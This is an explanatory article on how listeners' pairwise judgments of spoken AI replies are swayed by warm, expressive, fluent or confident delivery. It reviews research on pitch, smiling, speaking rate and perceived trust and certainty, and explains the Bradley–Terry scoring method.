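# Listener bias toward warm, expressive delivery in pairwise ratings of spoken replies

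## What is being compared when people rate two spoken replies?

Listener bias toward warm, expressive delivery is the tendency to judge a spoken answer more favourably because the voice sounds warm and expressive. It matters for talking software, such as voice assistants and customer-service agents, because developers rank these systems, and sometimes train them, by having people hear two replies to the same request and pick one. If listeners choose partly by voice, the ratings count a preference for the voice as a preference for the answer. The size of the effect depends a good deal on what listeners are asked to judge, and they do not always pick the reply with the livelier voice.

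Suppose someone asks a voice assistant to convert an oven temperature of 350 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius. Reply A is "That's about 177 degrees", in a level, slightly bored voice. Reply B is "That's about 190 degrees", with an audible smile and a lift on the number. Reply A is correct, while Reply B is 13 degrees too hot, enough to spoil some cakes. A listener hears both and votes for B, but the vote alone does not show what the listener liked about it.

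### Content and delivery

Content is what a reply says, including its words, their accuracy and their usefulness. Delivery is how the reply sounds, including the voice itself, its prosody, its pace and its emotional tone. In the oven example, the number is content and the smile is delivery. As a rule of thumb, whatever a transcript keeps is content, so a friendly phrase such as "happy to help!" would count as content. The rule is imperfect because sarcasm can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its words, and a listener can mishear a mumbled "seventeen" as "seventy".

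Prosody is the pitch movement, timing, loudness and emphasis of speech. Researchers break it, along with the quality of the voice, into measurable parts:

| What a listener hears | What researchers measure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate | hertz |
| Lively or flat melody | Spread of F0 around the speaker's average | semitones |
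| Pace | Speaking rate | syllables per second, or words per minute |
| Pauses | Silences of 0.2 seconds or longer, between clauses and inside them | number of pauses |
| Loudness | Level of the signal | decibels |
| Emphasis | How much words differ in pitch, loudness and duration combined | standard deviation across words |
| Rough, breathy or creaky voice | Jitter and shimmer (irregularity in the timing and strength of successive vocal-fold cycles); the strength gap between the two lowest harmonics | per cent; decibels |

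Semitones suit comparisons between voices because people hear pitch proportionally, and a rise of twelve semitones doubles F0 wherever the voice starts. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured several synthetic voices from their listening study. One female voice averaged 206 hertz with a standard deviation of 2.8 semitones, and one male voice averaged 114 hertz with a standard deviation of 4.1, so the male voice's pitch varies more. Measured in hertz, the order would flip, because one standard deviation upward is about 37 hertz for the female voice and 31 for the male. A higher voice would then look more expressive merely for being higher.

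These features also tend to occur together. The most expressive voice in that set, with a pitch spread of 5.4 semitones, was also the fastest, at 200 words per minute compared with 158 for the female voice. A listener who chose it may have liked the melody, the speed, or something else about the speaker that these numbers don't measure.

### One trial, step by step

In a pairwise comparison, a listener hears two clips and chooses one or declares a tie. In the version that Broukhim and colleagues ran on spoken replies, the participant first reads the conversation up to the latest request, then hears the two replies in turn, without being able to skip on the first listen. The participant may then replay either clip; in 23% of trials, people went back to the first after hearing the second. The participant also rates each reply from 1 to 100 on two sliders with the numbers hidden, one for the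 content of the answer and the other for the clarity and naturalness of the speech. Finally, the participant chooses A, B or a tie. Trials took a little over two minutes on average.

People can read two written answers side by side, but they have to hear two spoken replies one after the other, and the order affects their ratings. Participants in this study tended to rate the second reply higher. They did the same with written replies that appeared one at a time, so the cause seems to be the sequence and not the sound. The usual remedy is to play every pair in both orders, to different people, which cancels the advantage across the group but not within any single vote.

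Studies also differ in what they let vary between the two clips, which limits what can be learned from a vote. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, used the same words in both clips, so the clips differed only in delivery. The main experiment of Broukhim and colleagues used two different replies in one synthetic voice. Comparisons of whole products usually vary both words and delivery. In *EgoVoice* (2026), a paper on an assistant that speaks to people about what their camera sees, online workers compared two versions of the assistant. One version won 36% of the votes, the other won 33%, and 31% were ties. *EgoVoice* attributes this result to one version having better timing and the other better content, with listeners valuing the two about equally. That may be right, but the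 votes would look the same if most listeners had noticed neither advantage.

*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of software that cleans up noisy recordings, notes that a "no preference" option goes against the ISO standard for paired comparisons and that its effects are still debated, but that it tends to make results more precise. The option is mainly useful because it separates "these sound alike" from "people disagree". Without it, a listener who hears no difference must guess, and the guess counts as a preference. But a tie can also have more than one meaning. In *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on training spoken dialogue models, Chen, Ji and colleagues told annotators to declare a tie when two replies were indistinguishable and also when their strengths offset each other. If asked for a single verdict under that rule, a listener who noticed both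 the wrong number and the pleasant voice in the oven example could reasonably answer "tie", and so could one who noticed neither.

### The answer depends on the question

Girard and colleagues show most clearly that the result depends on the question, because they changed nothing else. Actors improvised as customer-service agents, and six commercial text-to-speech (TTS) systems read out the same 120 turns. Half of the listeners answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other half "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" When a synthetic voice was paired with the actor's own recording, listeners picked the synthetic voice in 19% of trials on the human-likeness question and 36% on the preference question. The ranking of the systems also changed, so a company could choose a different voice depending on which question it asked. The chance that listeners would choose Rime's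 system over an average one was 68% for human-likeness and 49% for preference. For Google's system, the chances were 33% and 49%.

Listeners can rate a voice as more human but less suited to its role. In *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026) had 150 people score clips from five TTS systems for human-likeness and for how convincing they were in each of five roles. The two scores rose together for the role of an actor (a correlation of 0.47), but for the role of an AI assistant, clips that sounded more human tended to be less convincing (a correlation of −0.44). The assistant result calls for some caution because each system contributed one voice and agreement between raters was low. Woszczyk and colleagues also suspect that much of the pattern comes from two systems, a steady, somewhat robotic one that people found right for an assistant and a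 very spontaneous one that they did not.

Listeners can interpret a word like "natural" in several ways. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) describes a test with four versions of the instruction. One left "natural" undefined, another asked for human-likeness, and the other two told listeners to imagine a native or a non-native speaker. An accent that sounds wrong for a native speaker may be expected from a non-native speaker.

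For spoken replies that differ in content, the protocol in Chen and colleagues is a good model of how to split the question up. Annotators compared replies from a newly trained model and its predecessor three times over:

- on helpfulness, with the instruction to ignore the pleasantness of the voice unless it got in the way of understanding;
- on naturalness, meaning prosody, timbre, fluency and fitting emotion;
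- overall, as the reply they would prefer as a user, considering both.

The new model won 64% of items on helpfulness, 66% on naturalness and 69% overall. The helpfulness figure may not reflect content alone, because the same three annotators judged all three questions on the same audio. The new model led on all three, so we cannot tell from these results whether the instruction to ignore the voice worked. The oven example would be a better test, because an annotator who followed the instruction would have to choose A on helpfulness and B on naturalness.

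The order of the questions also matters. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages. Raters first gave an overall verdict (A, B, both good or both bad), which the software locked before showing six narrower scales, including intelligibility, expressiveness and noise. The lock was meant to stop raters from rationalising their first impression. A classifier given only the six narrower judgments could reproduce the overall verdict 86% of the time, with expressiveness and intelligibility carrying the most weight. Some of that agreement may arise because a rater who has just chosen B then marks B up for expressiveness to match, which locking the verdict does not prevent.

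### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model is a formula that turns many pairwise choices into one strength score per item. If reply A has strength sA and reply B has strength sB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The probability that a listener picks one reply over another depends only on the gap between their scores, and equal scores give 50%. Suppose that B, the warm reply about the oven, has a score of 0.5 and A has 0. The probability that a listener picks B is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. In practice, researchers estimate the gap from listeners' choices. If 62 of 100 listeners choose B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 62/38, about 0.49. The model also predicts that a third reply with a score of 1.0 would beat A 73% of the time, even if no listener has compared the two. This prediction relies on the strong assumption that all replies fall on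 a single scale, which may not hold if listeners weigh accuracy in one pair and warmth in the next.

Fitted scores have an advantage over raw win rates, which depend on the opponents a system happened to meet. Researchers can also add terms to the formula, as Girard and colleagues did for the voice, the individual clip, the listener and the tendency to favour the clip in a given position. The basic formula does not cover ties, so researchers have to decide how to count them. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) counted a tie as half a win when they tallied preference rates. This choice matters because listeners in their study declared ties about a third of the time.

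Developers train a reward model on preference data, often using the Bradley–Terry formula, to score outputs that no person has rated. They then train a second model to produce outputs that score well, so whatever swayed the listeners can shape the second model's behaviour.

### Why the warmer reply won

Imagine three listeners who all vote for B, the reply with the wrong temperature.

The first listener could not make out the number in reply A because the voice dropped away at the end of the sentence. For this listener, delivery was part of quality, since an answer is not much use if nobody can make it out. *AudioJudge* (2025) provides a clearer case. It includes a set of 82 spoken instructions that call for a particular accent, emotion, volume or speed, so a reply with perfect words in the wrong manner fails. Even then, more expression is not automatically better. In *SpeechCritic* (2026),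 a paper on judging translated speech, annotators are told to consider whether the emotion matches the original speaker's and not to simply reward more of it.

The second listener believed that 190 was the correct figure because B sounded knowledgeable. This is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one attribute raises the rating of another. Broukhim and colleagues found a pattern that a halo effect would produce. When listeners rated a clip's audio quality one standard deviation higher, they also rated the answer's content about 7.8 points higher out of 100. But this correlation could have other causes. A listener impressed by an answer may rate the sound higher, and a listener in a generous mood may rate both higher. These explanations are hard to dismiss because one synthetic voice read every reply in the main experiment, so the sound itself varied little from clip to clip.

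The third listener knew that 177 was right but picked B because they liked the voice. This is a matter of taste, and it doesn't change what the listener believes about the content. If asked which reply was more accurate, the third listener would say A, unlike the second. Taste for particular voices matters. Girard and colleagues sampled eight voices from each system and found that voices within a system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems did from each other. Taste is a good basis for answering "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?", but it becomes a problem when someone treats the vote as evidence about the information in the reply.

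In the data, all three listeners look the same.

### A working test for bias

A preference for good delivery is a bias only when it changes listeners' judgment of something delivery has no bearing on, or when listeners give delivery more weight than their question and instructions allow.

The test adapts an idea from Huo and colleagues, who study AI models that rate speech. They use the term "acoustic shortcut" for cases where an easily heard cue sways a quality judgment although it is irrelevant to the criterion, or although human listeners would give it much less weight. Here human listeners are the ones being examined, so they can't be the standard, and the test relies only on whether a cue is relevant to the criterion. For example, Huo and colleagues asked people which of two clips had better naturalness and speech quality when the clips differed only in loudness, by 6 decibels (roughly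 double the amplitude). Listeners preferred the louder clip 61% of the time, with ties counted as half. The sample was small (88 judgments on 12 pairs), but if the preference is real, people also take this shortcut, and their agreement with one another does not make loudness a sign of better speech.

In the oven example, any influence of the smile is bias if listeners are asked which answer is more accurate, but not if they are asked which voice is more pleasant. Bias is harder to identify when they are asked which reply is better overall, because delivery should count for something and few instructions specify how much. Chen and colleagues did specify weights in another part of their work, where an AI judge scored candidate replies from 1 to 5 and content and delivery counted equally in choosing training pairs. If reply A scores 5 for content and 2 for delivery, and reply B scores 3 and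 5, B wins by 4.0 to 3.5. Under those weights, preferring B is not a bias despite its lower content score, and any objection has to be to the weights.

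## What do listeners infer from pitch, warmth and a smiling voice?

In the oven example, one listener believed the wrong temperature because the speaker sounded knowledgeable. Psychologists usually study such impressions by playing people a word or a sentence from a stranger and asking how trustworthy, competent or warm the stranger seems. Competence means ability, including intelligence, and warmth means good intentions, including kindness and sincerity. Trustworthiness could mean either, because people may trust someone's honesty or someone's skill.

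### Why pitch alone gives inconsistent results

Researchers have studied pitch more than any other vocal feature, and their results conflict. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies, 14 on human speakers and 10 on voice agents such as assistants and animated characters. Eleven of the human studies tested pitch. Listeners trusted lower-pitched voices more in four and higher-pitched voices more in two (in one of these, only for men's voices). Pitch made no reliable difference in another four, and in the remaining study its effect depended on what the speaker said. All ten agent studies tested pitch. Listeners trusted higher-pitched voices more in six and less in one, and pitch made no reliable difference in three. The reviewers did not pool effect sizes, so this tally counts small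 and large studies equally.

The agent results are less clear than they look. Two of the ten studies measured the pitch of the listener's own replies to the agent, not the agent's pitch. Others changed several things at once. One compared an "urgent" voice with a "calm" one. The urgent voice was higher, faster and more varied in melody, so any of the three could explain why listeners trusted it more.

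For human speakers, the reviewers suspect that the rating task matters. In studies of first impressions in English, listeners favoured higher pitch when they used rating scales, but lower pitch in one study that made them choose between two clips. The contrast is sharper than usual because two of the experiments drew on the same recordings. In *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) had 320 people rate 64 recordings of the word "hello", each under a second long, and men with higher voices came across as more trustworthy. McAleer, Belin and two other colleagues later made a higher and a lower version of 33 of those voices, and listeners asked to pick the more trustworthy version chose the lower one.

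The two experiments also differ in a way that may matter more than the task. The rating study compared different people, whose voices differ in much besides pitch, whereas the forced-choice study compared each person with an altered copy of the same recording. Five of the human studies in the review shifted the pitch of whole recordings up or down like this. Listeners trusted the lower version more in three, one of which used a seven-point rating scale. In a fourth, with male speakers only, they trusted the lower version more when the words were friendly and the higher one more when the words were antisocial. The fifth, in which listeners also saw faces, found no effect. So when only the overall pitch changes, listeners tend to trust the lower version more, whichever task they do.

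Listeners also respond to melody, which average pitch doesn't capture. A "hello" can rise, fall or dip at the same mean pitch, and listeners judge these versions differently. In *The sound of trustworthiness*, researchers altered the acoustics of "hello" and played the versions to 500 listeners. The versions they trusted more started high, dipped and ended high, while average pitch made no reliable difference. In *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation*, Ponsot, Burred and colleagues (2018) randomly varied the pitch of the French "bonjour" to find which variations made a speaker sound trustworthy or dominant. Their French listeners trusted higher pitch more, an exception to the pattern for shifted recordings. Both studies used only greetings, and nobody knows how well the melody of a trustworthy "hello" would work in a reply that gives, for example, an oven temperature.

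Findings also differ with the listener's language. Baus, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages*, played the same Scottish recordings of "hello" to Spanish listeners, along with Spanish speakers saying "hola". Pitch did not reliably predict trust for either word. The Spanish listeners trusted the Scottish voices more when they had a high harmonic-to-noise ratio, meaning more clean tone relative to breath or roughness. Native listeners had preferred the noisier voices. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues suggest that people hearing a foreign language value clarity, while native listeners may hear a little roughness as youthful. This explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess about a single comparison.

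Many studies cannot separate the effect of pitch from that of the speaker's sex. The study of friendly and antisocial words used only male speakers and female listeners, and the two agent studies built on investment games used only female voices. *Angry, old, male* (Schirmer, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) balanced the sexes among both speakers and listeners. Its listeners rated women's voices as slightly more trustworthy than men's, but the difference was reliable for only one of two test sentences. Listeners did not favour speakers of their own sex.

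Some of the inconsistency may come from the word "trustworthy". Only six of the 24 studies explicitly defined trust, and a listener judging a political speech may have a different kind of trust in mind from one taking medication advice.

### Warmth against competence

Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016), in *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, asked about the three traits separately. Four men and four women recorded a series of five vowels, with no words. The researchers made a higher and a lower version of each recording, each shifted by the same perceptual step, and set all the clips to the same loudness. The women's voices ended up at about 251 and 190 hertz, and the men's at about 137 and 82.

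The listeners were 27 adults blind from birth or the first month of life, and 23 sighted adults who kept their eyes closed. Each heard either the women or the men, and rated every clip for competence, warmth and trustworthiness on a scale from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"). Averaging the blind and sighted groups, weighted by size, gives these means:

| Trait | Women, raised pitch | Women, lowered pitch | Men, raised pitch | Men, lowered pitch |
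|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.46 | 4.46 | 3.55 | 4.12 |
| Warmth | 4.37 | 3.94 | 4.06 | 3.95 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.71 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 4.15 |

Lowering a woman's pitch made her sound a full point more competent (F(1, 201) = 30.2, p < .001) and about 0.4 points less warm (F(1, 201) = 8.6, p = .004). The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the remaining variation in ratings, so a larger value is harder to attribute to chance. Lowering a man's pitch also made him sound more competent (F(1, 146) = 6.03, p = .015), but it did not detectably change how warm he sounded (every F in the warmth model was below 0.3).

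Trust ratings rose with competence ratings. Listeners trusted the lowered voices more for both women (F = 9.5, p = .002) and men (F = 8.8, p = .004), even though the lowered women's voices sounded less warm. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of McAleer and colleagues, in which trust and warmth rose together across natural voices and both fell as competence rose. Perhaps people who hear only a vowel think of ability when asked about trust, but the ratings are not enough to confirm this.

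Blind and sighted listeners agreed on competence and warmth, so people evidently do not need to see faces to learn these associations. They differed on trust in women. Lowering the pitch of women's voices raised sighted listeners' trust from 3.77 to 4.83, but blind listeners' only from 3.65 to 3.95. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues suggest that blind people may be more cautious about whom they rely on because they often have to rely on others. They also suggest that high-pitched voices seem warmer because they sound feminine and listeners associate femininity with warmth, which may both help and hurt a man.

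Nobody rated the unaltered voices, so the results cannot show whether deep voices raise ratings or high voices lower them. Men usually speak at 100 to 120 hertz and women at 200 to 240, so the men's lowered voices were unusually deep and the women's raised voices unusually high. The gap between the lowered and raised versions was also large, at about 5 semitones for women and 9 for men.

A developer who raises the pitch of a female voice to make it friendlier could therefore make it seem less capable.

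### A positive tone and a lively one

Schirmer and colleagues separated valence, which is how positive or negative a voice sounds, from arousal, which is how calm or excited it sounds. A furious voice, for example, is high in arousal and low in valence. People often use "warm" and "expressive" as if they went together, which tends to mix up valence and arousal.

Twenty Singaporean speakers with acting experience, half of them young and half older, recorded two neutral sentences: "The politician faced his audience" and "The message reached its target". They spoke each one in 13 ways, including happy, sad, angry, confident and doubtful, which gave 520 clips. Thirty people rated the clips for valence and arousal, and 80 others, again half young and half older, rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy each speaker sounded. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, one listener's good mood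 could not raise both.

Positive tone (valence) predicted trust, but arousal did not. When valence rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by a factor of 1.9 (coefficient 0.65). The coefficient for arousal was only 0.02. It was slightly positive for one sentence and slightly, but not reliably, negative for the other. These estimates come from the 40 younger listeners, because only young people had rated the emotional tone.

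The researchers also measured the sound of each clip. The table shows how strongly four features went with each judgment, as coefficients per standard deviation:

| Feature | Trustworthiness | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | −0.27 | +0.53 | +1.65 |
| Spread of pitch | −0.02 (not reliable) | +0.51 | +0.86 |
| Length of the utterance | −0.73 | −0.61 | −0.48 |
| Harmonic-to-noise ratio | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.83 |

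Greater variation in pitch was linked to excitement and, less strongly, to positive tone, but not reliably to trust. Higher average pitch was linked to positive tone but to slightly less trust. Utterance length had the strongest link to trust. Because the number of syllables was fixed, shorter clips meant faster speech, which is also linked to how competent a speaker sounds.

This evidence therefore supports a bias toward warm delivery more than one toward expressive delivery, if warm means a positive tone. In practice, it is hard to change one without the other. According to *Good vibrations*, a review of how people voice positive emotions, happy voices are consistently higher, more varied in pitch and louder than neutral ones. A developer who asks a speech model to sound happier is likely to get more varied pitch as well, and a listener's vote won't show which change led to it.

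The valence result also warrants caution. The clips ranged from angry and sad to happy, so part of the slope may come from listeners distrusting hostile voices. An assistant that never sounds angry might gain much less by sounding cheerful instead of neutral. Two of the 13 instructions were to sound trustworthy and untrustworthy, so the recordings also reflect the actors' own ideas about a trustworthy voice. Schirmer and colleagues had previously published the data in a paper that was retracted because its acoustic analysis wrongly included the voiceless parts of speech. The corrected analysis supported the main results.

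### What a smile does to speech

The vocal folds produce a buzz, and the vocal tract (the throat and mouth above them) strengthens some of its frequencies. These strengthened bands are called formants, and their positions make an "ee" sound different from an "oo". Smiling spreads the lips and pulls back the corners of the mouth, which shortens the vocal tract and should raise the formants, just as a shorter organ pipe has a higher note. According to one theory, animals first drew back the corners of the mouth to sound smaller and therefore less threatening.

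Pitch comes from the vocal folds, so smiling doesn't necessarily change it. Pitch may still rise if the larynx moves up or the speaker is happy.

In *Acoustic-phonetic properties of smiling revised*, Barthel and Quené used video recordings of relaxed, unscripted Dutch conversations to compare the same speakers saying the same short words with and without a visible smile, 1,242 instances in all. Smiling speech was 4.3 decibels louder. Its pitch was about 1.1 semitones higher (some 7 hertz for a man speaking at 110 hertz), except in the word "ja" when listeners used it to show that they were following. F2 rose clearly only in the rounded vowel of words like "zo", by about 93 hertz, which is enough for people to notice. Smiling changes that vowel most because it pulls the lips in the opposite direction from rounding. F1, F3 and vowel length did not change reliably.

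The pitch rise from smiling is small compared with the 5 and 9 semitones in the vowel experiment, so those results may not apply to a smile. Loudness could matter more. Huo and colleagues found that listeners tended to prefer a clip that was 6 decibels louder, so unless researchers equalise the volume first, listeners may like smiling speech partly because it is louder. Barthel and Quené point out that speakers in a natural conversation usually smile because something pleases them, which makes it hard to tell whether the smile or the pleasure changes how they sound.

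*The Vocal Communication of Different Kinds of Smile* (Drahota, Costall and Reddy, 2008) reports a test of whether people can hear spontaneous smiles without seeing them. Eight speakers gave the same answer, "I do in the summer", to questions such as "Do you ever sunbathe?" and "Do you go skinny-dipping?" Two coders sorted the filmed answers by facial expression, and 11 listeners judged 64 of the clips by ear, choosing between an open smile, a suppressed smile and no smile.

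Listeners did best with Duchenne smiles, which also contract the muscles around the eyes. On a scale where 0 means that listeners could not tell a smile from no smile and 1 means that they always could, the average score was 0.71 for Duchenne smiles, 0.25 for smiles that used only the mouth and 0.30 for smiles the speaker was trying to hide. Listeners also missed many smiles, answering "no smile" 44% of the time although only a quarter of the clips had none.

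Some of the listeners' mistakes were systematic. They said "no smile" less often for higher-pitched clips (a correlation of −0.35), but the speakers had not consistently raised their pitch when they smiled. Drahota and colleagues conclude that people have an idea of how a smile should sound and apply it to strangers whether or not it fits. Judgments also varied greatly by speaker. Listeners heard no smile in 73% to 77% of the clips from three of the speakers but in only 8% of those from a fourth, though every speaker was smiling in about three-quarters of their clips. A synthetic voice modelled on the fourth speaker could sound as if it were always smiling.

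Listeners can hear a smile in a voice without a change in pitch. In *Uncovering mental representations of smiled speech using reverse correlation*, Ponsot, Arias and Aucouturier (2018) took one man's "ah", at a constant pitch, and produced hundreds of variants by randomly boosting and cutting 25 frequency bands. Ten listeners heard the variants in pairs and chose the one that sounded more smiling. The researchers then used reverse correlation, subtracting the average of the rejected variants from the average of the chosen ones, to find the pattern that listeners associate with a smile. In this pattern, the formants F1 and F2 were higher, and F2, F3 and F4 were stronger. Earlier research on whispering, which has no pitch, also supports the finding. The listeners were not very consistent, however. When the researchers repeated 100 pairs, eight listeners gave the same answer 68% of the time,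 and the other two did no better than chance.

The cue is also weaker in whole sentences. In *Emotional contagion to vocal smile*, researchers applied the smiling pattern, or its opposite, to emotionally neutral sentences, and participants identified which was which 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So listeners can hear a smile from the formants alone, but most of what makes a natural smile easy to hear probably comes with the amusement behind it.

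### How fast, how shared and how accurate

Listeners form an impression of a speaker before the end of a sentence. Lavan (2023), in *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, played 618 people clips lasting between 25 and 800 milliseconds to measure how much sound they needed before their ratings agreed. Agreement about dominance was high after only 25 milliseconds. Agreement about other traits, including trustworthiness, started low to moderate and grew with the length of the clip. Pinheiro (2025), in *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, reviews recordings of brain activity and estimates that listeners process age and sex about 100 milliseconds after a voice begins, and trustworthiness after 350 milliseconds or more. These figures are compatible because Lavan varied how much of the voice people heard, while the brain recordings show how long they took to process it.

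Both oven replies open with "That's about", which takes half to three-quarters of a second at the typical English rate of four to six syllables a second. Many listeners will have an impression of the speaker before they hear the temperature.

Listeners also tend to form similar impressions of a speaker when the words change. Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer (2018), in *Judgements of a speaker's personality are correlated across differing content*, compared judgments of the same speakers from a single word and from a sentence, and found that the two were correlated. However, in two studies that Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed, people sounded more trustworthy in clips of two or three seconds than in a single word or vowel.

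Researchers often report that listeners agree closely about voices, and it is worth asking whose agreement they mean. Schirmer and colleagues report a reliability of 0.967, which is nearly perfect, but that is the reliability of the average of 80 listeners. The standard formula for the reliability R of an average over k raters is

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. Setting k to 80 and R to 0.967 gives an r of about 0.27. Two individual listeners would therefore agree only loosely, even though two panels of 80 would rank the clips almost identically. If ratings of spoken replies behaved the same way, a panel of three, the number that Chen and colleagues used, would reach about 0.52. A shared bias could then be hard to see in single votes and still decide the winner in a large poll.

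Listeners can agree closely and still be wrong, as they were when they took high pitch for a smile. Researchers can check judgments of smiling against video, but they have no equivalent check for trustworthiness. Schirmer and colleagues list the accuracy of trust impressions from the voice as a question still to be tested. They note that people judge some aspects of trustworthiness from faces slightly better than chance, so a similar result for voices is possible.

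Even if honest people do sound a little different, that cue would be useless for judging a synthetic voice, because a developer can pair any voice with any answer. In the oven example, the smile would sound the same whether the answer was 177 or 190.

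## Why do fluent, confident speakers sound competent and honest?

A speaker's hesitation might be related to whether an oven temperature is correct, though a smile in the voice is not. If Reply A were "That's about, um, 177 degrees?", spoken slowly and with a rise at the end, many listeners would trust the number less. They would have some reason to if the speaker were human, because people who are unsure of an answer often speak more slowly and quietly, with a rising pitch.

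Psychologists have two main explanations of why smooth speech is convincing. On the inference account, listeners treat delivery as evidence about the speaker. People who know an answer don't have to search for it, so effortless speech suggests knowledge. On the processing-fluency account, a message that is easy to take in feels right, and listeners mistake that feeling for a quality of the message. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students’ Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* (Serra and Magreehan, 2016) describes audiences as often using ease this way, even when the content is the same. Researchers use "fluency" for both a speaker's smooth delivery and a listener's ease, which makes the accounts easy to confuse.

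They lead to different expectations in at least three situations:

| Situation | If listeners infer knowledge from delivery | If ease itself is persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker may be bluffing | Smooth delivery loses its value or arouses suspicion | Smooth delivery still helps |
| The speaker only reads out someone else's words | Delivery should not affect belief in the words | Words that are hard to follow still seem less true |
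| Listeners judge how much they have learned | Delivery mainly changes their opinion of the speaker | Smooth delivery makes them feel they have learned more |

Both accounts could be right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, asked why people expect to remember words better when the print is large. They concluded that it is partly because large print is easier to read and partly because people believe easy reading helps memory. Their participants were reading words and predicting how well they would remember them, so the result may not carry over to judgments about a voice.

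### Speaking rate, competence and benevolence

In the 1970s, Brown, Strong and Rencher altered recordings so that listeners judged different versions of the same voice. In their first paper, *Perceptions of personality from speech* (1973), they widened or narrowed the pitch variation of eight speakers by 50%, and in two further studies they slowed voices down or speeded them up. Listeners rated slowed voices as less competent and speeded voices as less benevolent (kind and well-meaning). Voices with more pitch variation tended to sound more benevolent, but this effect varied more between speakers. Some of that inconsistency may come from the technology, because listeners took the rate-changed voices for normal speech 78% of the time, but the resynthesised ones only 50% to 58% of the time.

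Their next paper, *Fifty-four voices from two* (1974), changed several features at once. The researchers took recordings of two men and made every combination of three speaking rates, three average pitches and three degrees of pitch variation, which gave 27 versions of each man. Brown and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in the ratings each feature explained:

| Feature | Competence ratings | Benevolence ratings |
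|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 86% | 48% |
| Average pitch | 4% | 1% |
| Variation in pitch | 3% | 6% |

Slower speech again made the speakers sound less competent, and faster speech made them sound less benevolent. Flatter melody and higher average pitch lowered both ratings. The 86% figure depends on how far the researchers chose to change each feature, and it comes from only two men. The share could be much smaller in a natural set of voices, which may differ less in rate and more in other ways.

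Apple, Streeter and Krauss later found that speaking rate and pitch affect how honest and competent a speaker sounds. Listeners judged men less truthful when the researchers slowed their speech or raised its pitch.

These results are hard to explain by processing fluency, because slower speech should, if anything, be easier to follow. Listeners who infer knowledge from delivery have a reason to rate slow speakers lower, since a slow speaker may be struggling for the answer. But the easiest pace may differ between listeners. Feldstein, Dohm and Crown (2001), in *Gender and speech rate in the perception of competence and social attractiveness*, used 45 listeners and six speakers to test whether people prefer speakers who talk at about their own speed. Other researchers who review this work report that listeners give their highest competence ratings to such speakers. Speech at a familiar pace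 may be easier to follow, although people may also think well of those who resemble them.

### One pattern for certainty and honesty

Actors who try to sound certain may also try to sound dominant or friendly, so recordings of their voices don't show which sounds listeners use to judge certainty. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, instead identified these sounds from listeners' choices, using reverse correlation, the same method as in the smile experiment with one man's "ah".

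A man and a woman recorded ten invented two-syllable words, such as "bazin" and "vizou". The researchers flattened the pitch, evened out the loudness and set every word to 480 milliseconds. Software then randomly changed the pitch, loudness and speed at five points in each word, typically by about a semitone for pitch and 1.7 decibels for loudness. Twenty French listeners heard 880 pairs, each containing two versions of the same word from the same speaker. In one session they picked the version that sounded more certain. In another, a week apart, they heard the same pairs and picked the version in which the speaker seemed to be lying. One listener missed the second session.

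The patterns behind the two judgments were very similar. Voices sounded certain and honest when:

- the pitch fell instead of rising;
- the word was louder near its beginning;
- the speech was faster, although this effect narrowly missed statistical significance for honesty (p = .053);
- the pitch and the pace varied less.

Average pitch and average loudness made no reliable difference. This helps explain why studies that reduce pitch to an average give such inconsistent results, at least where trust depends on how sure the speaker sounds.

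The overlap also appeared in individual choices. Listeners picked the same version as both certain and honest 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers repeated a pair within a session, listeners gave the same answer only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that listeners who used an identical pattern for both questions would have agreed across sessions about 68% of the time. The observed 61% is nearly two-thirds of the way from chance to that ceiling, so the patterns overlap heavily but are not the same. With 19 listeners, the study could also have missed modest differences between the patterns.

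Using one vocal pattern to judge both certainty and honesty can mislead listeners, because a liar can be certain of the truth and an honest person can be unsure. If listeners hear both qualities in the same falling pitch and quick pace, they credit a confident speaker with honesty the speaker hasn't shown, while a speaker who voices honest doubt may sound deceitful. For researchers, high scores for "confident" and "honest" may reflect one reaction to the voice, so the second score adds less evidence than it seems to.

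Goupil and colleagues suggest that listeners are hearing mental effort. Effort tends to slow speech, make its pace less even and disturb the usual fall in pitch and loudness towards the end of an utterance. Answering takes more effort when people are unsure, and lying may take extra effort too, although studies looking for reliable signs of that effort in liars' behaviour have had mixed results.

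### What happens when the speaker might be bluffing

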